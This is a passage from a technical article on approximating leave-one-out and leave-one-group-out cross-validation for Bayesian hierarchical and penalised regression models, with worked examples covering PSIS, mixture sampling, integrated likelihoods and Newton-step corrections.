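$$q_{\text{mix}}^{(\alpha)}(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid y)\sum_j\frac{\alpha_j}{p(y_j\mid\theta)},\qquad \alpha_j\propto\hat p_{\text{PSIS}}(y_j\mid y_{-j}).$$

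The share of observation i is now proportional to α_i/p(y_i | y_−i), which would be the same for all observations if the PSIS estimates were exact. The PSIS estimates only have to be roughly right, because an error in α_i changes how many draws observation i gets but not the value the resulting estimate converges to. If PSIS is 3 nats too high for one observation, that observation's share is about 20 times too large, which is usually harmless with hundreds of observations.

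In one run of the hierarchical model with normal noise, which has 144 observations, balancing reduced the largest share from 99.8% to 1.5% and the error of the total from 4.4 to 0.5 nats. Over the whole benchmark, it reduced the root-mean-square error on 27 of the 36 combinations where Vehtari and Bockting ran both versions. On one of the Poisson regressions, this error fell from 84 to 4.2 nats. But balancing can't help much if the model is far too narrow for the data or a single fold has extreme influence. The other Poisson regression still had a bias of +106 nats after balancing.

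Balancing can also make the results slightly worse. If the observations are about equally hard to predict, no component dominates, and the changed weights only add variance. On a capture-recapture model, all runs of the ordinary mixture passed the 1-nat trust rule, but only 2% of the balanced runs did. On the Rasch model, the share of runs that passed fell from 93% to 54%. More draws solve this problem. With 16,000 draws instead of 4,000, the predicted error fell from 1.19 to 0.61 nats on the capture-recapture model and from 1.00 to 0.50 on the Rasch model, and every run passed. An analyst can predict this improvement, because the random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, and the predicted bias is inversely proportional to the number of draws.

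Balancing by default, as Vehtari and Bockting do, seems right because the gains can be tens of nats and the losses are fractions of one. The analyst still has to check that the chains have converged. On one model of pupil size, 20% of the balanced runs had a predicted error below 1 nat while the actual bias was +28 nats. In every one of those runs, either the convergence check or the k̂ of the values u_s gave a warning.

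### The workflow from cheapest to dearest

Vehtari and Bockting combine these methods into a sequence that starts after the ordinary fit and stops at the first result that passes. The computing requirements below are for the running example.

| Step | Extra cost | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| PSIS | negligible | every k̂ is at most 0.7 and the predicted error is below 1 nat |
| Moment matching as a check, if fewer than 8% of folds have a high k̂ | small | no k̂ stays above 0.7 and the predicted error of PSIS is below 1 nat |
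| Balanced mixture | about half an hour | the chains have converged and the predicted error is below 1 nat |
| Integrating out group parameters, where the model has them | depends on the model | PSIS or the balanced mixture now passes |
| Refits for all folds, with the CV bridge | 500 hours | every fold passes the bridge's checks |

Users who already have a good way to integrate out the group parameters can do that before using the mixture. Moment matching is optional, so users whose software lacks it can skip it.

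Computing time rises about a thousandfold between the mixture and the last step. That is acceptable for a model that fits in seconds, but few people will wait three weeks for one score. The sequence is designed to give an accurate leave-one-out value and includes neither selective refits nor K-fold cross-validation. With a slow model, it makes sense to try selective refits before the last step if PSIS flagged fewer than about ten observations, and ten-fold cross-validation otherwise. Even with seven flagged observations, the mixture should come first, since it takes one fit instead of seven.

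### Switching to ten-fold

Ten-fold cross-validation refits the model without each fold and draws directly from the resulting posterior, so it doesn't rely on importance weights. This usually reduces the computation error sharply, although outliers can still get too low a score, as with any refit.

However, this brings back the training-size bias, which is about 17 nats for a 300-parameter model in the running example, and the random assignment to folds adds some noise.

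This matters most when PSIS fails for only one of the models in a comparison. Since version 2.10.0, loo's comparison function marks such models, as *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* describes. Replacing only the marked score biases the comparison. If two models with 300 parameters each predict equally well, but one keeps its PSIS score and the other gets a ten-fold score, the second appears about 17 nats worse. Running both on the same ten folds takes another five hours, but most of the bias cancels.

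Using the same folds for both models helps less when the models differ in size, as in the earlier comparison of a 20-parameter model with a 300-parameter one. Using more folds works better here. Twenty folds would reduce the larger model's bias relative to leave-one-out to about 8 nats, but would take twice the computation.

For some hierarchical models, the parameter count greatly overstates the bias from smaller training sets. The cockroach model with an intercept per apartment has 267 parameters, but 262 are intercepts that each depend directly on a single count. When that count is left out, its intercept has no data of its own under either method. The smaller training sets in ten-fold cross-validation therefore affect predictions only through the five shared parameters, which lowers the ten-fold score by about 0.3 nats according to the earlier approximation. Mixing leave-one-out and ten-fold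 scores would do little harm here, provided that the leave-one-out score is accurate.

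## What should be left out of a hierarchical model, and how can it be computed?

What to leave out depends on what the model has to predict. Leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation suits predicting new observations from groups already in the data, and leave-one-group-out (LOGO) suits predicting new groups.

Anna Riha's case study *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation* does both on the verbal-aggression data, using 24 answers from each of 20 people. They answered no, perhaps or yes to whether they would curse, scold or shout in a frustrating situation. The model has three parameters for each person.

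| Division and computation | Total log score | Standard error | Folds with a high k̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO, plain PSIS | −376.0 | 15.5 | 0 of 480 |
| LOGO, plain PSIS | unreliable | – | 20 of 20 |
| LOGO, refits | −401.4 | 27.1 | – |
| LOGO, PSIS after integration by bridge sampling | −400.6 | 27.2 | 0 of 20 |
| LOGO, PSIS after integration by Laplace approximation | −400.9 | 27.2 | 3 of 20 |

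Guessing uniformly among the three answers would score −527, so the model is useful for both tasks. Its total score over the 20 people is about 25 nats lower when it predicts a new person. Plain PSIS can't compute the LOGO score, but PSIS works once we average out the person's own parameters. The remaining gap of 0.8 nats between refits and bridge sampling is in the expected direction, since refits tend to underestimate the score.

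### What a group's score measures

A gap of 25 nats over 480 answers may seem small for such a different task. The reason is that Riha scores each person's 24 answers jointly. By the chain rule of probability, the joint log score of group g is

$$\log p(y_g\mid y_{-g})=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_{g,t}\mid y_{g,1},\dots,y_{g,t-1},\,y_{-g}),$$

where m is the number of observations in the group and y_−g is the data from all the other groups. Only the first answer is predicted without any knowledge of the person. By the tenth, the model has nine earlier answers to go on.

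One could instead score each answer separately, without using the person's other answers. A simple normal model shows how much this matters. Suppose the population mean is known, people's true levels vary around it with standard deviation τ = 1, and each measurement adds noise with standard deviation σ = 1. Suppose also that a characteristic such as age explains half of the variance between people.

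| Scoring, with 24 measurements per person | Expected score per person | Gain from the characteristic, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | −34.5 | 0.4 nats |
| LOGO, measurements scored jointly | −35.7 | 6.5 nats |
| LOGO, measurements scored separately | −42.4 | 69 nats |

Including the characteristic barely improves the LOO score, because a person's other 23 measurements already reveal their level. An analyst who chose variables by LOO might therefore drop it and predict new people worse than necessary. If the aim is to predict a person's whole record, the separate score gives the characteristic too much weight, because it counts the same uncertainty about the person 24 times. The separate score is better suited to predicting the first measurement of each new person, and one should then average the 24 scores instead of adding them up.

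### Why removing a group breaks the weights

A hierarchical model has parameters b_g that belong to group g alone and parameters φ that all groups share. Ordinary software samples both, and plain PSIS computes its weights from the conditional likelihood p(y_g | b_g, φ), which treats b_g as known.

When the group's data are removed, only the population distribution p(b_g | φ) determines b_g. In the normal example with 24 measurements, the posterior standard deviation of a person's level is 0.2 with that person's data and 1 without them. Draws from the full posterior therefore cover about a fifth of the width they need to, and the few draws at the edges get enormous weights. Riha plots this for one person in a simpler version of the model. Removing one answer barely moves the posterior of the person's intercept, but removing all 24 changes it completely.

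For the normal model with known φ, the tail index of the weights follows from the same calculation as for a single observation. Leaving out the whole group gives

$$k_{\text{group}}=\frac{m/\sigma^2}{m/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2},$$

and leaving out one of its m observations gives k_group/m.

| Observations in the group | One left out, τ = σ | Group left out, τ = σ | One left out, τ = 3σ | Group left out, τ = 3σ |
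|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.995 |

Larger groups make leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation easier to approximate and leave-one-group-out (LOGO) harder. The LOO approximation fails for groups with a single observation if the groups differ a lot, as in the cockroach model with an intercept for each apartment.

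Plain PSIS can still work for LOGO when the groups are very similar. In the Stan forum thread *LOGO for Stock Returns*, a user has roughly 3,000 groups with about 300 observations each and a model that takes four days to fit. One suggestion in the thread is to add up the log-likelihoods within each group and run PSIS on the totals, which can work if each group's data carry little information compared with the population distribution. With 300 observations per group, the formula above gives k below 0.7 only if τ is less than about 9% of σ. The user had good k̂ values for single observations, but these don't show whether τ is that small.

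### Predicting the failures from the design

The pooling factor of a group, which Andrew Gelman and Iain Pardoe introduced in 2006, is the share of the information about the group's parameter that comes from the population distribution:

$$\pi_g=\frac{1/\tau^2}{I_g+1/\tau^2}.$$

I_g is the information in the group's own data, which is m/σ² in the normal model. The closer the pooling factor π_g is to 1, the more the group's estimate depends on other groups rather than on its own data. In the normal model, the tail index for leaving out a whole group is 1 − π_g, which is also the sum of the leverages of the group's observations.

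Aidan Bindoff's *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* tests whether these leverages predict which folds PSIS will flag under LOO. In 60 data sets simulated from a normal model, with many groups of only one observation, PSIS flagged 128 of 2,880 folds (k̂ above 0.7). The AUC was 0.96, meaning that a flagged fold had a higher leverage than an unflagged one in 96% of pairs. In 25 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, where 191 of 2,036 folds were flagged, the AUC was 0.81. Both AUCs pool folds from many fits, and folds from the same fit aren't independent, so the AUCs are less certain than the number of folds suggests. Within a data set, the rank correlation between leverage and k̂ averaged 0.75 for the normal model and 0.61 for the yes-or-no outcomes.

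In the normal model, the ranking of folds depends only on group size, so an analyst can work it out before fitting the model. With yes-or-no outcomes or counts, the information in an observation depends on its fitted mean, so calculating the leverage requires one fit. After that fit, k̂ takes almost no extra computation, which makes the leverage much less useful. The pooling factor is most useful for planning. If a model takes days to fit and many groups have one or two observations, it's worth deciding in advance how to integrate out the group parameters and saving the output needed to do so.

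### Integrating out the group's parameters

The integrated likelihood averages over the group's own parameters before any weights are computed:

$$p(y_g\mid\phi)=\mathrm{E}_{b_g\sim p(b_g\mid\phi)}\big[p(y_g\mid b_g,\phi)\big].$$

This average is an integral over all possible values of b_g. For LOGO, each draw then gets the weight 1/p(y_g | φ). For LOO in a group with several observations, the remaining ones still inform b_g, so the likelihood of observation i is a ratio of two such integrals:

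$$p(y_i\mid y_{g\setminus i},\phi)=\frac{p(y_g\mid\phi)}{p(y_{g\setminus i}\mid\phi)},$$

where y_g∖i is the group's data without observation i. Neither change affects the held-out density being estimated. Averaging the conditional likelihood over the posterior of both b_g and φ gives the same answer as averaging the integrated likelihood over φ alone.

Integrating over b_g does change the weights. For a given φ, the integrated weight is the average of the conditional weights over b_g, and by the Rao–Blackwell theorem this averaging can never increase the variance. The integrated weights vary only with φ, which all the other groups help to determine.

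Normal data give a closed form. Let η_i be the prediction for observation i without the group's offset b_g, and suppose that b_g is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Then

$$y_i\mid y_{g\setminus i},\phi\;\sim\;N\!\left(\eta_i+\frac1P\sum_{o\ne i}\frac{y_o-\eta_o}{\sigma^2},\;\;\sigma^2+\frac1P\right),\qquad P=\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac{m-1}{\sigma^2},$$

where the sum runs over the other observations in the group. In the eight-schools model, each school has a single observation, so the sum is empty and P = 1/τ². For a draw with μ = 8 and τ = 5, the school with an estimated effect of 28 and a standard error of 15 gets the density of a normal distribution with mean 8 and variance 15² + 5² = 250. The log density is −4.48. The school's own θ no longer appears, so it can't produce an extreme weight.

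In the benchmark of Vehtari and Bockting, integration reduced the bias of PSIS to at most 0.38 nats on eight of the nine LOGO models. It also helped refits, lowering their root-mean-square error from 0.74 to 0.09 nats for a model of exam scores with 73 groups.

Bindoff also varied the number of draws. On the flagged folds of the normal model, integrated PSIS with 250 draws had a root-mean-square error of 0.17 nats per fold, while plain PSIS with 8,000 draws still had an error of 0.27. For a slow model, applying integrated PSIS to the existing draws is therefore much better than running the chains for longer.

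### When there is no closed form

For most other outcomes, the integral has to be approximated separately for every group and every draw. Four methods are common.

Simple Monte Carlo draws many values of b_g from the population distribution and averages the likelihood over them. It needs no derivatives but becomes inefficient when each group has many parameters. If one draw in four is close enough on each parameter, one in 64 is close enough on three parameters at once, and about one in 16,000 on seven.

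Quadrature evaluates the integrand at fixed points and takes a weighted sum. It is very accurate for one parameter, but with 15 points per parameter, three parameters need 3,375 points and seven need about 171 million.

The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand by a normal curve around its highest point. Write q(b) for p(y_g | b, φ) p(b | φ), b̂ for the value that maximises it, K for the number of parameters in b, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of −log q at b̂. The approximation is

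$$\log p(y_g\mid\phi)\approx\log q(\hat b)+\tfrac K2\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log|H| .$$

This only requires an optimisation for each group and draw, and it is exact when q has the shape of a normal curve.

Bridge sampling estimates the integral as a normalising constant, using a short MCMC run for the group's own parameters. It is accurate but takes a lot of computation. With 4,000 posterior draws and 20 people, Riha's version needs 80,000 short chains. If work is measured as steps times observations, that is roughly a hundred times the work of the 20 single-chain refits it replaces. This ratio falls as the number of groups grows, because each short chain uses only one group's data while each refit uses everyone else's. With all 316 people in the original data set, the ratio would be about six, and using a tenth of the draws would then make bridge sampling less work than refitting.

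A 2026 summer-school poster by Jedhoff, Riha and colleagues, *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, compared these options on the full verbal-aggression data, measuring computation by the number of evaluations of the likelihood and its gradient. When each person had three parameters, simple Monte Carlo followed by PSIS was accurate and needed the fewest evaluations. When each person had seven, it failed, and the Laplace approximation followed by PSIS was the best choice. The full paper by Riha, Jedhoff, Bürkner and Vehtari (2026) also includes quadrature and moment matching. Vehtari and Bockting report that the paper found that moment matching lowers k̂ without always improving the estimate, and that refits can be unreliable for LOGO.

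### Errors that k̂ cannot detect

None of the usual diagnostics detect the error from approximating an integral. If the integral is too low by about the same amount for every draw, the weights keep their proportions and k̂ looks fine.

For example, suppose that each person gives one yes-or-no answer, and that the log-odds of a yes vary between people with mean zero and standard deviation 2. By symmetry, the probability that a new person answers yes is exactly 0.5. The Laplace approximation gives 0.485, so the log probability is 0.03 nats too low. That error is harmless for one person, but it adds up to 9 nats over 300 people.

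Vehtari and Bockting found a larger error of this kind with the full verbal-aggression data, in a model with five parameters per person. With the plain Laplace approximation, the integrated PSIS estimate was 22 nats too low, even though the largest k̂ was 0.44 and all 100 runs passed the trust rule. Mixture sampling gave the same wrong answer because it used the same integral.

This qualifies the poster's advice on the Laplace approximation. An error of 22 nats over 316 people is 0.07 nats per person, or 1.4 nats over 20 people, which would be hard to notice in a small test like Riha's. Vehtari and Bockting remove the error by correcting the Laplace approximation with importance sampling, which takes about 128 evaluations of the integrand per draw and group. The correction works best when the integrand has a single well-behaved peak. The integrand may not have one in Student-t and beta-binomial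 models, so for these Vehtari and Bockting prefer quadrature if each group has only one or two parameters.

Quadrature can also go wrong. On one of the pupil-size models, a rule with 64 points spread over the population distribution gave a score between 4.5 and 7 nats too low, again with normal diagnostics. This is probably because the integrand for a person with 120 measurements has a very narrow peak, which most of the 64 points miss. A rule with only 15 points centred on the peak of each integrand was accurate to a few tenths of a nat. Analysts can check for this problem by increasing the number of points until the score stops changing. For the other methods, the best check is to compute the integral in a second way for a few groups and draws.

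### A model comparison that depends on the computation

These computation errors can change which model an analyst chooses. Bindoff's main example uses 236 seizure counts from 59 epilepsy patients, each observed at four visits. As in the cockroach example, one candidate is a Poisson model in which every count has its own random effect, so each observation is a group of one. The other is a negative binomial regression without random effects.

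PSIS flagged 97 of the 236 folds for the first model and none for the second.

| Method for the Poisson model | Its lead over the negative binomial (nats) | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PSIS | 39.3 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| PSIS, with refits for the 97 flagged folds | 11.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Integrated PSIS | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

With plain PSIS the evidence for the random effects looks overwhelming, but with integration the two models are practically tied. Moment matching left 37 of the 97 flagged folds above the threshold, and its errors were as large as those of plain PSIS. It shifts and stretches the draws, which is a poor way to represent a parameter that has lost all its data and so follows the population distribution.

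The second row of the table is more surprising, because it uses the standard remedy of refitting every fold that PSIS flags. It still differs from the integrated score by 7.9 nats, mostly because of the 139 folds that weren't flagged. Their errors average less than 0.06 nats per fold, but nearly all are in the same direction. When Bindoff refitted the model exactly for 40 folds chosen across the range of k̂, plain PSIS was already about 0.09 nats too high for folds with k̂ between 0.55 and 0.7. For hierarchical models with many tiny groups, refitting every flagged fold can therefore still leave an error large enough to decide a close comparison.

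On the same 40 folds, the integrated estimate had a root-mean-square error of 0.017 nats and practically no bias. This check is weaker than it sounds because, when a group has only one observation, a refit draws the missing parameter from the population distribution and so computes the same integral by a different method. The agreement does show that the quadrature was accurate, and the result hardly changed when Bindoff widened the range of the quadrature points. The refits covered only 40 of the 236 folds, so the lead of 3.1 nats is still an estimate, though a well-checked one.

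### When the shared parameters move too

Integration deals only with the group's own parameters, but leaving out an observation or a group also moves the shared parameters φ, sometimes by a lot. Bindoff separates an observation's influence into a part that acts through its group's parameter, which predicts where plain PSIS fails, and a part that acts through φ, which predicts where integrated PSIS fails.

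The second part is largest when there are few groups, because each group then has a strong effect on the estimated spread τ. Bindoff simulated normal models with four to six groups, some with only one observation, and refitted the model for all 2,340 folds. Integrated PSIS still had k̂ above 0.7 on 65 folds. Its root-mean-square error was 0.53 nats on those folds and 0.07 on the rest, so a high k̂ did indicate where the approximation was worse. Refitting only those 65 folds, 3% of the total, reduced the overall error from 0.11 to 0.07 nats, compared with 0.39 for plain PSIS.

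Integrated PSIS fails for this reason on one model of pupil size in Vehtari and Bockting's benchmark, which has data from 20 people. Leaving out one person moves the shared parameters so far that the estimate is 27 nats too high. The trust rule rejected every run, so an analyst would have been warned.

Crossed groups, such as the verbal-aggression data's grouping of answers by both person and question, are harder. If both have random effects, each answer depends on two group parameters, and Bindoff's software uses plain PSIS instead. LOGO for new people is easier than LOO here because one can integrate over the person's parameters and leave the question effects among the sampled parameters, since the other people's answers still determine them.

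### Grouped K-fold

Grouped K-fold cross-validation assigns whole groups to folds, so it estimates performance on new groups, as LOGO does, but with only K refits. If the 1,000 observations in the running example came from 50 groups of 20, LOGO would take 25 hours for its 50 refits, while grouped ten-fold would take five hours for its ten.

Leaving out several groups at a time adds some training-size bias, which is often small because, as in the cockroach model, it comes only from the shared parameters. By the approximation used earlier, p shared parameters lower the total by about p/(2(K − 1)) nats. Riha's model has ten shared parameters, so grouped ten-fold would be about 0.6 nats too low and LOGO, with 20 folds, about 0.3. Both biases are negligible next to a standard error of 27. The approximation is rough with so few groups, though, and the bias could be larger if τ is poorly determined.

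The stock returns model has 3,000 groups and takes four days to fit, so LOGO by refitting would take about 33 years. The thread also mentions leaving out only some of the groups, but ten such refits would take 40 days and score only ten groups. Grouped ten-fold cross-validation is clearly a better use of those 40 days because it would score all 3,000.

When a fold contains several groups, each group should get its own joint score so that the total remains comparable with LOGO. Each refit still has to average over the parameters of the held-out groups, and this averaging can fail badly for large groups. Using the integrated likelihood inside each refit avoids that problem.

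Integrated PSIS is the natural first choice for a slow model because it requires no refits and usually works when there are many groups. Grouped ten-fold cross-validation is better when each group has too many parameters to integrate reliably, or when integrated PSIS flags many groups.

### Data without ready-made groups

Some dependent data, such as daily temperatures, have no obvious groups to leave out. Predicting a left-out day from the days before and after it is interpolation, which is much easier than forecasting next week. Suppose that each day's deviation from the seasonal average has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the next day's, decaying geometrically over longer gaps. The error variance is then 0.10 for a prediction from both neighbours and 0.77 for a forecast seven days ahead. Also leaving out the three days on each side raises the interpolation's error variance to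 0.40.

Liu, Van Niekerk and Rue (2025), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, similarly argue that LOO mainly measures short-range prediction. Latent Gaussian models, which include many models for maps and time series, assume that each observation depends on an underlying value and that these values have a joint normal distribution given a few shared parameters. The 2022 preprint of the same title proposes leaving out a set of other observations along with each one being predicted. The software chooses these sets automatically and adjusts the joint posterior to remove their contribution, without refitting the model. The method is available in the R package R-INLA, which fits latent Gaussian models by numerical approximation instead of MCMC.

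Choosing the left-out set automatically is convenient, but the choice doesn't account for how far ahead the user wants to predict. In the temperature example, the error variance ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on how many neighbours are left out, so the size of the set largely determines the score. For forecasting, it is more direct to fit the model to past data and score it on later data, as the stock-returns thread also suggests.

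## How is leave-one-out approximated for models fitted by optimisation?

PSIS needs draws from a posterior, which many slow models lack because an optimiser fits them by finding the single set of parameters that minimises a loss. For these models, approximate leave-one-out (ALO) replaces each refit with a one-step correction to the full fit. The correction extends an identity that is exact in linear regression.

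### The exact shortcut in linear regression

In a least-squares fit, let ŷ_i be the fitted value for observation i, r_i = y_i − ŷ_i its residual and h_i its leverage. Let ŷ_−i be the prediction for observation i from a fit without it.

Now replace y_i with ŷ_−i and fit the model to all n observations. The altered point lies exactly on the leave-one-out fit, so including it changes nothing, and the fitted value is ŷ_−i. Moving the outcome from y_i to ŷ_−i has therefore moved the fitted value from ŷ_i to ŷ_−i. The fitted value moves h_i times as far as the outcome, which gives

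$$\hat y_i-\hat y_{-i}=h_i\,(y_i-\hat y_{-i})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y_i-\hat y_{-i}=\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

With a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.2, the left-out residual is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. One fit therefore gives all n left-out residuals exactly. The same argument works for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, as long as the penalty stays the same when an observation is left out.

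### One Newton step

Logistic regression and many other models minimise an objective of the form

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(y_j,\,x_j^\top\beta)+\lambda R(\beta).$$

Here x_j is the vector of inputs for observation j, β is the vector of coefficients, and x_j^⊤β is the linear predictor, which in logistic regression is the log-odds of a yes. The loss ℓ is usually minus the log score, R is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Let β̂ be the minimiser, and let ℓ′_i and ℓ″_i be the first and second derivatives of observation i's loss with respect to its linear predictor, evaluated at β̂.

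At β̂ the gradient of the full objective is zero. Removing observation i takes away its contribution, so the gradient of the remaining objective is −ℓ′_i x_i. Newton's method approximates an objective by a quadratic with the same gradient and curvature, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. One such step from β̂ gives

$$\tilde\beta_{-i}=\hat\beta+\big(J-\ell''_i\,x_ix_i^\top\big)^{-1}x_i\,\ell'_i,$$

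where J is the matrix of second derivatives of the full objective. The matrix in brackets is different for every observation, which seems to require n inversions. But it differs from J only by a multiple of x_i x_i^⊤, and the Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of such a matrix from J⁻¹. Writing H_i = x_i^⊤J⁻¹x_i, the left-out linear predictor is

$$x_i^\top\tilde\beta_{-i}=x_i^\top\hat\beta+\frac{\ell'_i\,H_i}{1-\ell''_i\,H_i}.$$

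*Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula in this form. H_i is large when observation i has unusual inputs that the other observations and the penalty do little to constrain. The product ℓ″_i H_i acts as the leverage. When the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′_i = −r_i, ℓ″_i = 1 and H_i = h_i, so the formula reduces to the exact shortcut. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) notes that the step is exact whenever the objective without observation i is quadratic.

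A logistic regression with only an intercept is simple enough to check by hand. Its loss has derivatives ℓ′_i = p_i − y_i and ℓ″_i = p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the fitted probability of a yes. If five of ten outcomes are yes, the fitted log-odds are 0. Refitting without one yes changes them to log(4/5), or −0.223. For the omitted observation, ℓ′_i = −0.5, ℓ″_i = 0.25 and H_i = 0.4, so the ALO correction is −0.2/0.9, or −0.222.

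The approximation is worse when the curvature changes between the full fit and the leave-one-out fit. If two of the ten outcomes are yes, leaving out one yes and refitting lowers the log-odds by 0.693, while ALO estimates a drop of 0.556.

### The infinitesimal jackknife

The infinitesimal jackknife, an older approximation, drops the denominator. It calculates how β̂ responds to a tiny reduction in the weight of observation i, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero, which gives a correction to the linear predictor of ℓ′_i H_i. This ignores that removing an observation also removes its curvature, which lets the estimate move further. The infinitesimal jackknife therefore makes only a fraction 1 − ℓ″_i H_i of the Newton correction.

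For linear regression and a training residual of 1, the two formulas give these left-out residuals:

| Leverage | Newton step (exact) | Infinitesimal jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 1.90 |

The infinitesimal jackknife can at most double a residual, so it is too optimistic for influential observations, much as WAIC is. In the running example of 1,000 observations, a regression with 20 coefficients has an average leverage of 0.02, and the difference from exact leave-one-out hardly matters. With 300 coefficients the average leverage is 0.3, and the infinitesimal jackknife understates a typical correction by about 30%.

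In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) measured this on logistic regressions for images, text and sound. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitted each model, and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. The influence function, which is another name for the same first-order estimate, typically underestimated the changes. Adding up the Newton corrections of the removed observations came much closer to the refits, even on a set of dog and fish pictures with 2,048 features and only 1,800 images. The two estimates agreed when observations far outnumbered features or when the penalty was strong. The denominator took negligible extra time to compute in all their experiments, so there is little reason to omit it from the estimate for models like these.

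Adding up single corrections works less well when the removed observations resemble each other. Suppose a group has five observations with identical inputs, each with a leverage of 0.1 and a residual of 1. A linear regression fitted without the group has residuals of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for all five. Summing the single Newton corrections gives 1.56, and the infinitesimal jackknife gives 1.5. Leave-one-group-out therefore needs a joint Newton step that removes the curvature of the whole group at once. This requires inverting one small matrix per group, with as many rows as the group has observations.

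### Cost and conditions

Once the model has been fitted, a single factorisation of the matrix J provides the corrections for all n observations. With p coefficients, this takes on the order of p³ + np² operations. If p is larger than n and the penalty is smooth and curved, a rearrangement reduces this to n³ + n²p. In *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018) fitted a model with 10,000 coefficients to 3,133 observations from recordings of a rat's neurons. Exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds (almost 17 hours) on one laptop, while ALO took seven seconds.

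The derivation depends on several conditions, including that the objective has a unique minimum. Otherwise, J may have no inverse and different refits may reach different solutions. A penalty often ensures a unique minimum. Without one, if only one of the ten outcomes in the intercept-only logistic regression is yes, leaving it out sends the log-odds to minus infinity, but ALO lowers them by only 1.11 and gives a finite score.

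The loss must also be smooth, since the formula uses its second derivative. The second derivative of absolute error, for example, is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined.

The optimiser must also have converged. If it stopped early, the gradient at β̂ isn't zero, and a refit run to convergence would move away from β̂ partly because it finishes the optimisation. The correction doesn't include that movement, so it approximates neither a converged refit nor one that stops early in the same way.

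ALO keeps λ fixed when it leaves out each observation. If the analyst chose λ using the same data, the score doesn't account for how that choice might have changed without the observation. The lowest ALO value over many candidate penalties is therefore slightly optimistic, as the lowest exact leave-one-out value would be.

### When parameters are as numerous as observations

ALO is most useful when p is close to n or larger, because K-fold cross-validation with few folds can then be badly biased. Least squares with independent normal inputs shows why. If the noise has variance σ² and the model trains on m observations, its expected squared error on new data is

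$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{m-p-1}\right).$$

The reducible part of the error depends on how many more observations than coefficients there are. Leaving out a fifth of the data can remove much of that surplus. With n = 1,000, the expected errors in units of σ² are as follows.

| Coefficients | Final model | LOO | Ten-fold | Five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.020 | 1.020 | 1.023 | 1.026 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
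| 700 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 4.52 | 8.07 |

With 700 coefficients, five-fold cross-validation gives an error estimate more than twice the final model's error. It inflates the reducible error by 202%, compared with 67% for 500 coefficients. The earlier rule of about 25% assumed a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data.

A penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Rahnama Rad and Maleki simulated the lasso, a regression whose penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. They used 250 observations and 1,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, and averaged the results over 500 data sets. Three-, five- and ten-fold cross-validation all overestimated the true error, though by less with more folds, and leave-one-out had the smallest bias. They link this to a known threshold effect, in which the lasso can go from recovering the right coefficients to failing when the number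 of observations falls only moderately.

They then proved that ALO is close to exact leave-one-out in this setting. If n and p grow in proportion, the largest error among the n left-out linear predictors shrinks like 1/√n, apart from powers of log n. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a loss and a penalty with smooth second derivatives, and an objective whose curvature stays above some positive value. It doesn't require most of the true coefficients to be zero. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020) completed the argument in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error* by showing that exact leave-one-out estimates the prediction error well in high dimensions.

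For model comparison, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because an error of order 1/√n in the average score is an error of order √n in the total. The sampling error of the total, about 32 nats in the running example, grows at the same rate. The theorem alone therefore can't ensure that ALO comes close to the 1-nat standard that Vehtari and Bockting set for Bayesian models. When p is fixed, however, Rahnama Rad and Maleki show that the error of the total goes to zero as n grows.

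Their simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. They compared ALO with exact leave-one-out for linear, logistic and Poisson regression, with ratios of observations to coefficients of 5, 1 and 0.1. The two error estimates were close over a wide range of penalty strengths. ALO became less accurate when λ was extremely small, especially with more coefficients than observations. This is probably because the leverages then approach 1, so ALO divides by numbers close to zero, which magnifies any error. Both estimates were usually lowest at much larger values of λ, so the problem rarely affects the choice of λ.

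### Penalties with corners

The lasso penalty has a corner at zero, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero but also means the penalty has no second derivative there. Rahnama Rad and Maleki replaced the corner with a smooth curve, applied the Newton formula, and then let the curve approach the corner. In the limit, the coefficients at zero drop out of the formula, leaving the ordinary Newton correction for the active set, the variables with nonzero coefficients. For squared error, the correction divides each lasso residual by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the leverage in an unpenalised regression on the active variables alone.

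The formula assumes that no coefficient enters or leaves the active set when an observation is left out. Suppose a lasso estimates one mean μ from ten values by minimising half the sum of squared errors plus 5|μ|. If the values sum to 6, the estimate is (6 − 5)/10 = 0.1. Leaving out a value of 0.5 gives (5.5 − 5)/9 = 0.056, and ALO gives exactly the same result. Leaving out a value of 2 reduces the sum to 4, which is less than the penalty weight of 5, so the refit sets μ to zero. ALO doesn't account for the corner of |μ| at zero and gives (4 − 5)/9 = −0.111.

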